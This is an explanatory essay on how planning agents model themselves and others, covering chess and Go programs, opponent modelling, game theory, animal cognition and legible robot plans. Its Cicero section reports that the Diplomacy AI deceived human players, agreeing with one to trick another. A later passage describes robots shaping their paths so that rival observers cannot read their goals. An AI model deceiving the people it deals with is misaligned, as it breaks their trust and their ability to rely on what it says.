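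Peter Jansen used a similar idea in chess endgames with a queen against a rook, where the side with the rook loses against perfect play. Among equally good moves, his program chose the one that left the opponent with the smallest proportion of correct replies. The method assumed only that people are more likely to go wrong when few of their moves are correct, so it needed no knowledge of the individual opponent.

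In tournaments, programmers often modelled the opponent themselves. Donkers describes how they chose openings that a particular opponent had handled badly, made a program more aggressive or defensive, or adjusted its "contempt factor", which determines how willing it is to accept a draw. They might set the program to accept a draw from a winning position against a strong opponent, or to refuse one from a losing position against a weak opponent.

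The importance of an accurate opponent model also depends on how a program searches. Goodman and Lucas (2020), in *Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?*, tested two search methods on a simple real-time strategy game. One builds a tree of possible moves from sampled continuations, and the other uses an evolutionary algorithm to improve whole sequences of its own actions. The evolutionary method was much more sensitive to errors in its opponent model.

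### One network for both players

The tree-building method, Monte Carlo tree search, became the basis of AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero, which plays chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. AlphaZero runs a series of simulations, using a neural network to select which moves to explore, rather than examining every move to a fixed depth.

Cohen-Solal and Cazenave (2026), in *Minibal*, describe the network's two outputs. For any position s, it gives a value, which estimates how well the player to move will do, and a probability for each legal move. At each position in a simulation, the search follows the move a with the highest score on this formula:

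Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average result of the simulations that have tried move a from position s, and P(s, a) is the probability the network assigns to that move. N(s) is the number of earlier simulations that passed through the position, and N(s, a) is the number of those that chose the move. The number c sets how much weight the search gives to moves it hasn't explored much.

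Suppose c is 1 and the search has passed through a position 16 times. It chose a first move 15 times, with an average result of 0.30, and a second move once, with a result of 0.20. The network's probabilities for them are 0.8 and 0.2. Their scores are

First move: 0.30 + 0.8 × 4/16 = 0.50

Second move: 0.20 + 0.2 × 4/2 = 0.60

The next simulation therefore tries the second move, although its result so far is worse. If that move keeps doing badly, the last part of its score will shrink and the search will go back to the first move. When a simulation reaches a position that isn't yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the search adds the result to the averages of all the moves that led there. When time runs out, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

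AlphaZero's search uses the same network and formula on both players' turns, reversing the sign of the values so that each side tries to win. Its opponent in the search is therefore another AlphaZero, just as a minimax program's opponent is a copy of itself. But AlphaZero's search averages over simulations instead of taking the best result at each position, so its values are closer to those of the fixed-policy equation, with the search's own choices as the policy, than to those of the best-policy equation. The two sets of values become more alike as the simulations concentrate on the strongest moves.

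The move probabilities also serve partly as a self-model. AlphaZero trains by playing against itself, and after each game the training process adjusts the network's probabilities towards the proportion of simulations that each move received. The network learns to predict which moves a full search would choose. During play, the program can use the network to estimate quickly which move it would choose later, after searching from a new position. A minimax program can predict its later moves only by using its shallower search.

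A program can play well without a separate policy network. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave describe Athénan, a minimax-based program that learns an evaluation function from self-play but doesn't learn a policy. It has won 57 gold medals at the Computer Olympiad, a competition for board-game programs, and they write that it outperforms AlphaZero in many games. Its self-model is implicit, like the instruction in Ruth's notes to take the larger number.

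Cohen-Solal and Cazenave's own program, Minibal, is designed to give people a close game. On the opponent's turns, the search assumes the opponent will play to win. On its own turns, the first version chose moves that led to results as close as possible to a draw, and it lost too often. A later version chooses the narrowest win it can find. In the A/B example, if 0 is a draw, it would choose B, because a win by 2 is narrower than a win by 4. The paper's subtitle, "Balanced Game-Playing Without Opponent Modeling", means that the program needs no information about the particular person it is playing. It still has to assume something about that person's moves, as the weak claim requires.

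### Networks that predict people

A policy network can also learn to predict human moves. The best-known example in chess is Maia, released in 2020. Researchers trained nine versions of it on games from the website Lichess, each for a different level of playing strength. Without look-ahead, each version correctly predicts about half of the moves made by players at its level. Maia-2, from 2024, is a single network that takes both players' ratings into account.

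Such a network could supply the missing q in the A/B example by estimating how often players at the opponent's level would make a mistake after B. This would avoid Donkers's first objection to Reibman and Ballard's formula, because the network can learn that some correct replies are harder to find than others. A chess player could also use the network as a self-model, to estimate how likely someone at their level is to find the precise moves after a rook sacrifice. But the estimate would describe players of that strength in general and might be inaccurate for a particular player.

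Maia's training data consists of positions, ratings and moves, with nothing about what the players believed or wanted. Maia therefore shows that a program can predict human moves fairly accurately without a programmer building in theory of mind.

### A network trained on the agent's own behaviour

The predator experiment by Yoo and colleagues, described in the first section, compared two self-models for planning. One was the policy network that already chose the agent's unplanned actions, and the other was a separate network trained on the agent's past actions. Both planners reached the goal far more often than an agent that didn't plan. Their success rates differed by only about one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40).

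The gap was much bigger in some of their other tests. The table gives success rates in per cent:

| Test | No planning | Shared network | Separate network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small map (10 units) | 62 | 86 | 88 |
| Medium map (20 units) | 28 | 56 | 87 |
| Large map (30 units) | 8 | 18 | 49 |
| Agent freezes near the predator | 42 | 72 | 81 |
| Agent flees near the predator | about 97 | 98 | 93 |

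Yoo and colleagues attribute the results on larger maps to exploration. An agent with a separate network tried a wider range of actions during training, so it found the goal more often. This is a practical advantage, but it doesn't show that the agent planned better because it predicted itself more accurately.

The freezing test is more relevant. The researchers gave the agent a reflex that made it stop whenever the predator came too close, regardless of its policy network's output. An agent that plans with its policy network will predict that it runs away in situations where it will freeze. The separate network is trained on what the agent did, including freezing, so the planner can use its predictions to keep the agent away from the predator. The 8-point improvement fits the accuracy claim.

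The fleeing test fits this explanation less well. The separate network should have learned that reflex too, but the agent that used it scored 5 points worse. Yoo and colleagues expected the network to help less here because running away is close to the action the policy would produce anyway, but that doesn't explain why the network lowered the score. They also tested only one kind of environment, so the freezing result is a promising example but doesn't establish a general finding about self-models.

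### Does AlphaGo have a self-model?

In the Antikythera chapter *Other Minds*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas thinks that AlphaGo models only the world and the possible paths through it, not its opponent's psychology or a self.

A path through a game of Go is a series of moves by two players, so AlphaGo has to estimate which moves each player is likely to make. It uses its policy network to do this for both sides. The network was first trained on games between strong human players, so it began as a model of how people play. In the planning sense, then, AlphaGo has both a self-model and an other-model. But nothing in its design represents either player's beliefs or goals, including what Lee Sedol, the champion it beat in 2016, knew, wanted or was worried about.

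AlphaGo is therefore a counterexample to the strong claim but not the weak one, because its search must fill in later moves to have anything to compare.

Agüera y Arcas adds that AlphaGo analyzes the board afresh on every turn and has no memory of its earlier plans. He says this needn't be a weakness in principle, because the best move in Go doesn't depend on the game's history or the opponent. If the best strategy from last turn is still the best, a new search can find it again. Assuming that the opponent will play perfectly also protects the program from someone who plays badly on purpose to set a trap.

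This is right if the "best move" means the one with the best guaranteed result. If it means the move that will do best against a particular person, the opponent matters, as the A/B example shows. The argument also assumes that the program can consider all the strategies available to it, and Agüera y Arcas acknowledges that AlphaGo can't. Its search depends partly on chance, so it may choose an unusual move because the search found a very good result far ahead, then fail to find that result on a later turn and play a move that rules it out.

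Suppose each search has a 30% chance of finding a particular win, independently of the others. A search that finds it will rate the first move as winning. But once the program plays that move, the next search has only a 30% chance of finding the win again. The program has overestimated how well it will play later, like the chess player who sacrifices a rook but can't find the moves that follow. This supports the accuracy claim, even for one of the strongest players in the world.

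AlphaGo has some protection against this. After each turn it keeps the part of its search tree that is still relevant, along with the simulation results for it, so it doesn't start from nothing. But it has no equivalent of the intentions that Bratman describes, so nothing commits it to the line of play it found earlier. If new simulations favour another move, it plays that one.

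## Planning among agents who also predict the planner

A chess player has left a bishop undefended. Her opponent doesn't notice and moves a pawn elsewhere. She could now move the bishop to safety, but he missed it once and may well miss it again, so she uses her turn to build up an attack instead. She also moves quickly and tries to look bored, because a long pause might make him wonder what she was worried about.

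Suppose the attacking move is worth one pawn to her compared with saving the bishop, and losing the bishop would cost her three. If he spots it with probability p, attacking is worth 1 − 3p, so she should attack only if p is below a third. Say that p is 20% after a quick move and 50% after a slow one. The attack is then worth 0.4 pawns if she plays it quickly and −0.5 if she plays it slowly, although the pieces end up on the same squares. To see the difference, she has to think about her opponent:

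1. His reply depends on whether he looks at that part of the board.
2. Whether he looks depends on what he thinks is on her mind.
3. He can't see her thoughts, so he judges from the board, her face and the clock.
4. So she has to work out what those things tell him, and choose her speed accordingly.

She therefore needs a model of his model of her. It differs from the self-model she uses to predict her own later moves, because she knows that she is worried about the bishop and he doesn't. Her plan depends on what he believes about her beliefs, which makes this second-order theory of mind. (Opponent-model search, from the last section, also relies on a model of how the opponent expects the program to play.)

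A player who had noticed over hundreds of games that people look harder after a long pause could move quickly to avoid scrutiny, without considering anyone's beliefs. But if her opponent knows that she usually takes two minutes over a move, a sudden quick reply might make him suspicious. Her past games would then be a poor guide unless many of them were against people who knew her habits.

### Holmes and Moriarty

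The opponent may also be predicting how she expects him to react, and this reasoning can continue indefinitely. The economist Oskar Morgenstern illustrated the problem in 1928 with a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes is on a train from London to Dover, where he can catch a boat to the Continent. Professor Moriarty, who wants to kill him, follows in a faster train. Holmes's train stops once on the way, at Canterbury. If Moriarty is going to Dover, Holmes should get off at Canterbury. But if Moriarty expects that, he will stop at Canterbury too, so Holmes should stay on to Dover. If Moriarty expects Holmes to stay on, Holmes should get off at Canterbury after all.

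Any prediction that names one station is wrong once Holmes knows about it, because he will choose the other, just as Bob the rebel does the opposite of what a machine predicts. Morgenstern used the story against economists who assumed people had perfect foresight. He argued that if Holmes and Moriarty could both foresee everything, including each other's decisions, neither could ever decide. He thought only an arbitrary decision could end this chain of predictions, but researchers have since found less arbitrary ways to end it.

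### Stopping after a few levels

A planner can simply stop reasoning at some depth. The standard example is a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. A "level 0" player picks at random, which gives an average of 50. A level 1 player expects everyone else to be at level 0, so she picks two thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level 2 player expects everyone else to be at level 1 and picks 22.2. In general, a level k player picks

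50 × (2/3)^k

This falls to 14.8 at level 3 and approaches 0 as k increases. If everyone picks 0, nobody can do better by picking something else.

Most people don't pick 0. In experiments the economist Rosemarie Nagel published in 1995, first guesses averaged about 37, so the best guess was about 24.5. The *Financial Times* ran the game as a competition in 1997, and its readers' guesses averaged about 19, which made 13 the winning number. In both cases, someone who reasoned all the way to 0 would have lost to someone who stopped after two or three steps. To win, a player has to judge how many steps the others will take and go one step further.

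Albrecht and Stone describe a refinement by Colin Camerer and colleagues, in which players at each level expect a mixture of all the lower levels. Camerer's group fitted this model to a large collection of human games and found an average reasoning depth of 1.5. At that average, a level 2 player in the guessing game would expect 40% of the others to be at level 0 and 60% at level 1. Their average guess would be 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, so she would pick 26.7 instead of 22.2. The population would average about 33.5, which is fairly close to Nagel's result.

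Many programs choose an action by simulating other agents' decisions to a fixed depth. Program A simulates agent B's decision, which requires simulating what B expects A to do, and so on. At the fixed depth, the program assumes something simple, such as random play. It then works back up, using the result at each level to find the best action at the level above, until it reaches its own choice. Harmen de Weerd and colleagues tested such programs against each other in repeated rock-paper-scissors and in negotiation, and found little benefit from going deeper than level 2.

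One weakness is that each player assumes everyone else reasons less deeply. If two players both do this, at least one of them is wrong. Players can also do well without theory of mind. A player who knew that previous groups had averaged 37 could pick 24.5 without thinking about anyone's beliefs. But guesses fall as the same group keeps playing, so in later rounds the last round's average will overestimate the next one.

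### Looking for an equilibrium

Game theorists usually end the regress by looking for predictions that stay correct when everybody knows them. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's policy is a best reply to the other players' policies, so nobody gains by changing policy alone. Holmes and Moriarty have no equilibrium in which each always picks the same station, but they have one in which both choose at random with the right probabilities.

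John von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out these probabilities in their 1944 book, *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. They gave Moriarty the following scores and gave Holmes the opposite ones:

| | Holmes goes to Dover | Holmes gets off at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| Moriarty goes to Dover | 100 | 0 |
| Moriarty stops at Canterbury | −50 | 100 |

Moriarty scores 100 points for catching Holmes and loses 50 if Holmes reaches the boat. If Holmes gets off at Canterbury and Moriarty goes to Dover, the score is 0 because the chase continues. Suppose Moriarty goes to Dover with probability p. He then averages 100p − 50(1 − p) if Holmes goes to Dover, and 100(1 − p) if Holmes gets off at Canterbury. The two averages are equal, at 40, when p is 0.6. A similar calculation shows that Holmes should get off at Canterbury with probability 0.6. With these probabilities, they end up at the same station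 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% of the time.

Each can now predict the other's policy correctly without gaining from it, since Moriarty averages 40 whichever station he chooses. So neither has a reason to revise his plan.

This calculation requires both men to know the scores. In the 1960s John Harsanyi extended the method to players who are unsure of each other's payoffs, by assuming that everyone knows the probability of each possibility. Albrecht and Stone consider this rather impractical for someone designing an agent that will meet strangers. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, raise two other objections. A game can have several equilibria with no clear way to choose among them, and an equilibrium doesn't tell a player what to do if the others aren't following it.

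### Adding other agents to what the planner is unsure about

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi instead treat the other agent as part of the situation that a planner has to find out about. They start from a standard framework, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a POMDP, a planner that can't see everything gives a probability to each possible state of the world, updates these probabilities as it observes more, and chooses the action with the best expected long-run reward.

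Their example is a game with two doors. The agent gains 10 if it opens the door with a prize behind it and loses 100 if it opens the door with a tiger behind it. It can also listen for a growl, which lowers its score by 1, and it hears the growl from the correct side 85% of the time. After one growl from the left, opening the right-hand door is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so the agent should listen again. If it hears a second growl from the left, it is 97% sure the tiger is on the left, and opening the right-hand door is worth about 6.7.

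Suppose a neighbour can also open doors, and the tiger moves to a random door whenever the neighbour opens one. An ordinary POMDP can represent the neighbour only as noise, such as a 20% chance each turn that a door opens. Because the tiger may have moved between growls, two growls make the agent only 95% sure, and opening the door is worth about 4.8. The agent also can't learn about the neighbour, so its estimate stays at 20% however long they play.

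In an *interactive* POMDP, each possible state includes a model of the neighbour as well as the tiger's position. Suppose the agent thinks the neighbour is equally likely to be one of two people. One picks at random between listening, opening the left door and opening the right door. The other is careful and will listen first. If neither door opens on the first turn, the probability that the neighbour is the random one falls to

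(1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 1/4

The agent can now rely more on the growls it hears.

To predict the careful neighbour, the agent works out what someone with that neighbour's hearing, payoffs and beliefs would do. Those beliefs may include beliefs about the agent, so the agent ends up with a model of itself as the neighbour sees it. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call such models "intentional" and simpler ones "subintentional". The simpler ones include random choice and fictitious play, which predicts actions from a tally of past ones. Because the framework allows both kinds of model, it doesn't assume the strong claim. The agent's observations determine which kind it relies on.

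The number of planning problems grows quickly with each level of nesting, however. If an agent considers ten models of its neighbour, and each of these considers ten models of the agent, it has a hundred planning problems to solve at the second level and a thousand at the third. With unlimited nesting, it can only approximate the best plan. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore also define a version with a fixed depth, which again requires choosing where to stop. They report that interactive POMDPs give solutions at least as good as those from ordinary POMDPs, and usually better. This is to be expected if the agent's list of models includes one close to the neighbour's real policy, but the agent could still do badly if the list has no such model.

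### Using oneself as the model

A planner that has just met someone has little evidence for choosing between models of them. It can start by asking what it would do in their place. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) adopts the principle that a machine without evidence about another agent should simulate it using its own thinking. Psychologists call the view that people understand others this way "simulation theory". Its main rival, "theory-theory", holds that people rely on something like a scientific theory of minds, which children form and test as they grow up.

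Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built agents that work this way. Their method, Self Other-Modeling, uses one neural network for both players. The network takes in the state of the game, a player's own goal and a guess at the other player's goal, and it outputs the probability of each action. The agent uses it twice on each turn:

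1. After the other player moves, the agent runs the network from that player's position and adjusts its guess at their goal until the move they made becomes more likely.
2. It then runs the network from its own position, using its own goal and the new guess, to choose its action.

The researchers compared these agents with three others: one that ignored the other player's goal, one with an extra output that predicted the other player's next action, and one that used a separate network to make that prediction. They also trained an agent that knew the other player's true goal, to show the best performance that could be expected.

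In the first game, two players spend ten steps each collecting coins of three colours. Each player has a secret colour, and they share a reward equal to the square of the number of coins they collect in one player's colour, plus the square of the number in the other's, minus the square of the number in the third colour. So if they collect four coins of each secret colour and one of the third, they both get 16 + 16 − 1 = 31. Self Other-Modeling beat all three alternatives. The agents that predicted actions were right about half the time, but they picked up as many coins of the third colour as of their partner's, so predicting a partner's next step evidently wasn't enough for them to work out which coins the partner wanted.

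In the second game, which was competitive, each player had to collect the ingredients for a recipe, and there weren't enough for both. Self Other-Modeling agents won about 75–80% of games against the three alternatives, which won about 15–20%. The agent that knew its opponent's goal beat Self Other-Modeling by a wide margin.

In the third game, one player had to stand on a switch to hold a door open while the other walked through it to a goal. Self Other-Modeling still did best on average, but its lead over the agents that predicted actions was smaller. The player at the switch had to work out which door its partner wanted, and could use its own network for this only if it had also learned to play the partner's role. Inferring the goal also took longer than in the other two games, where 80% of correct inferences came within five steps.

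These results support the accuracy claim and show that representing a partner's goal can be more useful than predicting the partner's next action. They don't show that representing goals is necessary, because a better action predictor might have done as well. The agents also didn't search ahead, so the experiment tested other-models but not their use in look-ahead.

The method relies on the other player being similar. Suppose a partner picks up the nearest useful coin first, while the agent would go straight for its own colour. The agent will see the partner take a red coin and may conclude that red is the partner's colour. Adding more guesses won't help, because the agent always settles on whichever goal best explains the moves and can't conclude that the partner simply plays differently. The simulation also contains an assumption about the agent itself. When the agent runs the network from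 its partner's position, it enters its own true goal as the partner's guess. It therefore assumes that the partner has already worked out its colour, which is unlikely to be true at the start of a game. Raileanu and colleagues leave players unlike oneself to future work. (An exact copy raises a different problem, because predicting the other player then also means predicting one's own present choice.)

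### Cicero

Meta's Cicero (2022) plays Diplomacy with people instead of copies of itself. In this board game, seven players fight over a map of Europe. They can't win without help, so they negotiate in private before each turn, but their promises aren't binding and they all reveal their moves at once.

Cicero had a language model for writing messages and a separate planner for choosing moves. The planner began with a network trained on games between people, which estimated how likely each player was to make each move, given the board and the conversation so far. It then adjusted these estimates repeatedly, on the assumption that players do roughly what people usually do but lean towards moves that benefit them:

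π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

Here τ(a) is the probability that a person would make move a, and Q(a) is how good the move is for that player if the others behave as currently predicted. The number λ sets how closely the prediction stays to typical human play. Suppose people would attack in 30% of such positions and hold back in 70%, but attacking is worth 0.1 more than holding back. With λ = 0.1, the formula raises the probability of an attack to about 54%.

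Cicero predicted each player's moves from the conversation and from what everyone else, including Cicero, was likely to do. The predictions therefore took some account of how the others would respond to Cicero's likely moves. Cicero then chose a good reply to the predicted moves, while also preferring moves that fitted what it had said. The language model wrote messages based on the planner's intended moves for Cicero and for the player it was talking to.

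Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league against 82 people. Its average score was more than twice theirs, and it finished in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Cicero based its predictions on records of human behaviour and an estimate of what each player stood to gain, without explicitly listing what the players believed. Its results therefore only partly support the strong claim, but they are good evidence that predicting the particular kind of player one faces can matter.

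Later work has questioned how well Cicero cooperated. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran about two dozen more games between Cicero and people. They found that Cicero usually won but was much weaker at persuasion and deception, so its results came mostly from good tactics. *AI deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) disputes Meta's description of Cicero as largely honest, citing a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to trick England. By 2025, researchers had built software that lets general-purpose language models play the full game without special training.

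### When a player can ignore who the opponent is

A serious objection to all this modelling is that in a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium policy is safe against any opponent. Someone who chooses rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability will average zero even against an opponent who knows the policy in advance, because every throw by the opponent is equally likely to win, lose or draw. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that every such game with a finite number of strategies has a policy that guarantees its player at least a certain average result.

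Some animals seem to benefit from randomness in a similar way. A cockroach startled by a gust of air runs in one of several preferred directions, apparently chosen at random. The cockroach doesn't need to model the predator to do this, and Antikythera points out that it works even against a predator that understands the cockroach completely.

In these games, the objection refutes the strong claim but not the weak one, since calculating the policy still requires assuming that the opponent makes the best possible reply. The accuracy claim can still hold too, because playing safe can mean missing a chance to win. Against someone who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, always playing paper wins 50% of games and loses 25%, for an average gain of 0.25 per game. The equilibrium policy still averages zero. But an opponent who notices the change can switch to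 scissors and win every game. A cautious player could play paper in one game out of five and use the equilibrium policy otherwise. This gains only 0.05 per game against the original opponent, but can't lose more than 0.2 per game on average against any opponent.

Agents with shared interests face a different problem. Suppose two friends get separated in a city and can't contact each other. Each can wait at the station or the library, and each gets a payoff of 1 if they meet and 0 otherwise. Both waiting at the station is an equilibrium, and so is both waiting at the library, but they won't meet if one goes to the station and the other to the library. Either friend can guarantee a 50% chance of meeting by tossing a coin, but to do better they have to predict each other.

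A third player can break the guarantee even when the payoffs always add up to zero. Suppose three people each choose heads or tails. If one differs from the other two, that player pays each of them 1. If all three match, nobody pays. When everyone tosses a fair coin, each player averages zero and nobody can do better by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium. But if the other two always choose heads, a player who tosses a coin will be the odd one out half the time and lose an average of 1 per game, while a player who chooses heads will lose nothing. The other two may simply have the same habit, without having agreed to cheat.

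Diplomacy shows the same thing on a larger scale. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trained a program to play Diplomacy without negotiation, using only games against itself. The program became better than people at a two-player variant. In the seven-player game, it learned a style that was incompatible with that of programs trained on human games, which suggests that Diplomacy has several equilibria. This is why Cicero's designers kept its predictions close to human play.

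Having more than two players doesn't always cause trouble in practice. Pluribus, a poker program from 2019, beat professionals at six-player tables, although no theorem guaranteed that it would. It used a strategy learned mainly from self-play and didn't adapt to individual opponents. Poker players aren't allowed to make agreements and gain little from coordinating, so the problems that affect Diplomacy may hardly arise in poker.

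### Spiders, mice and large brains

There is better evidence that animals plan than that they model minds, even though hunting and avoiding being hunted might seem to require second-order models. *Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment with *Portia*, a spider that imitates trapped insects on its prey's web. Each spider stood on a tower from which it could see two boxes, one containing lures made from dead spiders and the other containing pieces of leaf. A separate walkway led to each box. To reach the lures, the spider had to climb down and first walk away from them, and the experimenters emptied the boxes as soon as it left the tower. Of 266 spiders, 251 chose the correct walkway. Each spider was tested only once and had never seen the apparatus before, so it can't have learned the route by trial and error.

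This is strong evidence that *Portia* can choose a route in advance. But a dead lure doesn't predict anything, so the experiment doesn't show that the spider considers what its prey expects. *Portia*'s web signals are more relevant, since it uses them to control how the other spider moves. Cross and colleagues think that much of *Portia*'s flexible behaviour is innate, so natural selection may have kept the signals that worked. In that case, the spider wouldn't need to remember which signals had worked before or model its prey's mind.

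A rule of that kind could also explain other apparently cunning behaviour. One species waits until its prey is busy wrapping an insect before crossing the web to attack. It may be responding to the wrapping itself, not to a belief about what its prey will notice. However, *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* argues that researchers shouldn't automatically start from the simplest explanation. *Portia* has excellent eyesight, belongs to a group with relatively large brain regions for learning and memory, and hunts many kinds of spider that behave differently. These facts give researchers some reason to expect complex cognition before running any experiments.

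*A robot-rodent interaction arena with adjustable spatial complexity* (Lai, Espinosa and colleagues, 2024) provides a more recent example, in mice. The mice had to cross an arena about 2.3 metres wide, full of obstacles, to reach a water reward. A robot chased each mouse when it was in view, searched for it when it wasn't, and fired two blasts of air if it came within 32 centimetres. The mice peeked round obstacles at the robot. They also seemed to lure it away from the place they needed to reach, much as some birds lure predators away by pretending to have a broken wing. The researchers knew of no earlier reports of such baiting in rodents.

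Antikythera says that a mouse in this experiment outsmarts the robot "using theory of mind". Lai and colleagues are more careful, writing that the mice were "seemingly" baiting it. To behave this way, a mouse would need to learn only that the robot comes towards it and that this leaves the exit clear. A more revealing test would be whether mice bait the robot only when it has a clear view of them. Even if they do, they might have learned which positions attract the robot without attributing any beliefs to it.

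The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey spent time with wild gorillas in the 1970s and noticed that they had little to do, because food was plentiful and predators were few. He concluded that they needed their intelligence mainly for living with each other. Robin Dunbar later found that monkey and ape species that live in larger groups tend to have more cortex, the brain's outer layer. According to his "social brain hypothesis", individuals who predict others better do better in their group, which makes everyone harder to predict and favours still larger brains. The number of relationships to track grows faster than the group. A child with twenty classmates has twenty relationships of their own, but about 400 more to track if they also follow how each classmate gets on with everyone else.

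A correlation between group size and cortex doesn't show what the extra cortex is for. *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (DeCasien et al., 2017) found that diet explained differences in brain size better than sociality did across more than 140 species. Octopuses are also a problem for the social hypothesis, because they are clever but mostly live alone. Antikythera suggests that they may need theory of mind to hunt and escape, but that makes the hypothesis much harder to test, since nearly every animal hunts or has to escape predators. Even if social life did drive the growth of primate brains, this would show that predicting others is useful, not that planning requires it.

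### Plans made for an observer to read

The chess player wanted her opponent to misread her, but a planner often aims to be understood. A person working beside a robot, for example, needs to know where it is going. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, call a plan legible if an observer can easily tell which of several possible goals it is for. They argue that making such plans requires second-order theory of mind. The robot has to act so that the observer correctly identifies its goal.

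Their method assumes that the observer expects the robot to be efficient. For each possible goal, it compares the cost of the best plan with the cost of the best plan that includes the actions so far:

R = cost of the best plan / cost of the best plan that includes the observed actions

The closer R is to 1, the more sense the actions make for that goal. The probability of the observed actions given a goal is proportional to exp(R/τ), and a smaller τ makes the observer draw firmer conclusions.

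For example, a robot waiter might be carrying soup to one of two tables. Both are six steps ahead, one three steps to the left and the other three steps to the right, so each is nine steps away if the robot moves only forwards or sideways. If it starts by going three steps forwards, R is 1 for both tables and a customer can't tell which table the soup is for. If it starts with three steps to the left, R is still 1 for the left-hand table but drops to 9/15 = 0.6 for the right-hand one, because getting there would now take 15 steps in total instead of 9. With τ = 0.2 and equal odds beforehand, the customer is now 88% sure that the soup is for the left-hand table.

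Turning early doesn't make the robot's plan less efficient here, but it would if there were chairs in the way. Persiani and Hellström tested their method on several standard planning problems and found that legible plans were generally less efficient. The possible gain in legibility varied between problems, and they had to add a term to the method to balance legibility against efficiency. Earlier experiments by Anca Dragan and colleagues suggest that legibility can be worth the lost efficiency. People who worked with a robot arm found that they collaborated more smoothly when its movements were legible.

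The plan has to be legible in the *observer's* model of the robot, which may be wrong. Suppose the robot knows that a chair blocks the direct route to the left-hand table, so it starts towards the right. A customer who can't see the chair will think the soup is for someone else. A robot that simulated the customer using its own knowledge would miss this. Self Other-Modeling would fail in the same way if the partner were unlike the agent using it. Persiani and Hellström therefore convert the robot's plan into the observer's terms before judging how legible it is. Their method uses a model of what the observer infers, but other legible planners may not need one, since a robot could also learn from experience that people get out of its way sooner when it turns early.

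Antikythera argues that being perfectly predictable is bad for an agent even when it is cooperating, because a partner that others can fully predict contributes nothing of its own. That may be true when partners are sharing ideas, but it doesn't apply to the robot waiter, because a customer who knows exactly where it is going still needs it to carry the soup.

Agents that know they are being watched are harder to model. Albrecht and Stone noted in 2018 that most methods for recognising plans assumed the observed agent was unaware of its observer. An agent that knows it is being watched can make its plan easier or harder to recognise. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) extends this idea to a robot with several observers, some of whom may see only part of its path. The robot may want a teammate to recognise its goal while a rival doesn't. If both can see the whole path and reason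 in the same way, no path will achieve this. If a wall hides the first few steps from the rival but not the teammate, the robot can turn towards its goal during those steps and then follow a route that would suit several goals.

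## Whether competent planning proves that the models are there

A minimax program's code shows how it models both players, but a trained neural network has no such code, only millions of numbers adjusted during training. Researchers have tried to find out whether a network that plans well must contain models of its surroundings, other agents and itself. Some have proved theorems about performance, while others have looked for the models inside particular networks.

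### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that anything that controls a system well has to model it. A regulator, in their sense, responds to disturbances to keep outcomes steady. Their examples include an airport control tower and a hunter aiming at a pheasant. They measured a regulator's success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is zero if the outcome is always the same and rises as outcomes become more varied. They thought their theorem applied to brains and could be the foundation of a "theoretical neurology".

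The proof is short:

1. Suppose that in some state of the system, the best possible regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, and that these lead to different outcomes.
2. It could instead always take the action that leads to the more common of the two outcomes.
3. The outcomes would then vary less, so it wasn't the best possible regulator after all.
4. So all the actions that the best regulator takes in a given state lead to the same outcome.
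5. It can drop all but one of them without changing anything. The simplest of the best regulators therefore takes exactly one action in each state.

This is all that "model" means in the theorem: the regulator's action depends only on the state of the system. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, a later essay, calls the paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading its author has seen in mathematics. Consider a gate that stays shut whoever turns up. The outcome never varies, so the gate is a perfect regulator, and it takes exactly one action for each visitor. By the theorem's definition, it is a model of its visitors. (Low entropy isn't the same as success in the everyday sense, either. A gardener who never waters anything gets very consistent results.)

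The proof also assumes that the regulator can observe the system's state directly, so it never has to infer anything. DAVE-2, the self-driving system that turns camera images into steering commands, could satisfy the theorem if it steered well enough, but it still couldn't predict where a left turn leads.

The essay then describes conditions under which a regulator does have to store something that deserves to be called a model. Suppose you hear a weather forecast in the morning and can keep only a short note of it. In the afternoon, a bookmaker offers you a ticket that pays $10 if it rains. If you knew that the price would be $5, you would only need to write down whether rain was more likely than not. But if the price could be anything, you would need to write down more, because you should refuse a $6.50 ticket if the chance of rain is 60% and buy it if the chance is 70%. For any two different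 forecasts, there is a price at which you should buy under one and refuse under the other, so your note has to record the probability of rain.

The proof applies to a regulator that makes the best possible decisions, keeps information from an earlier time, stores as little as it can and may later face any of a wide range of problems. Such a regulator has to store the probabilities of the system's possible states. These probabilities are a real model of the system's state, but they don't describe how the system will respond to an action.

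### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, also rely on variety, but their proof concerns how the world responds. Their agent receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

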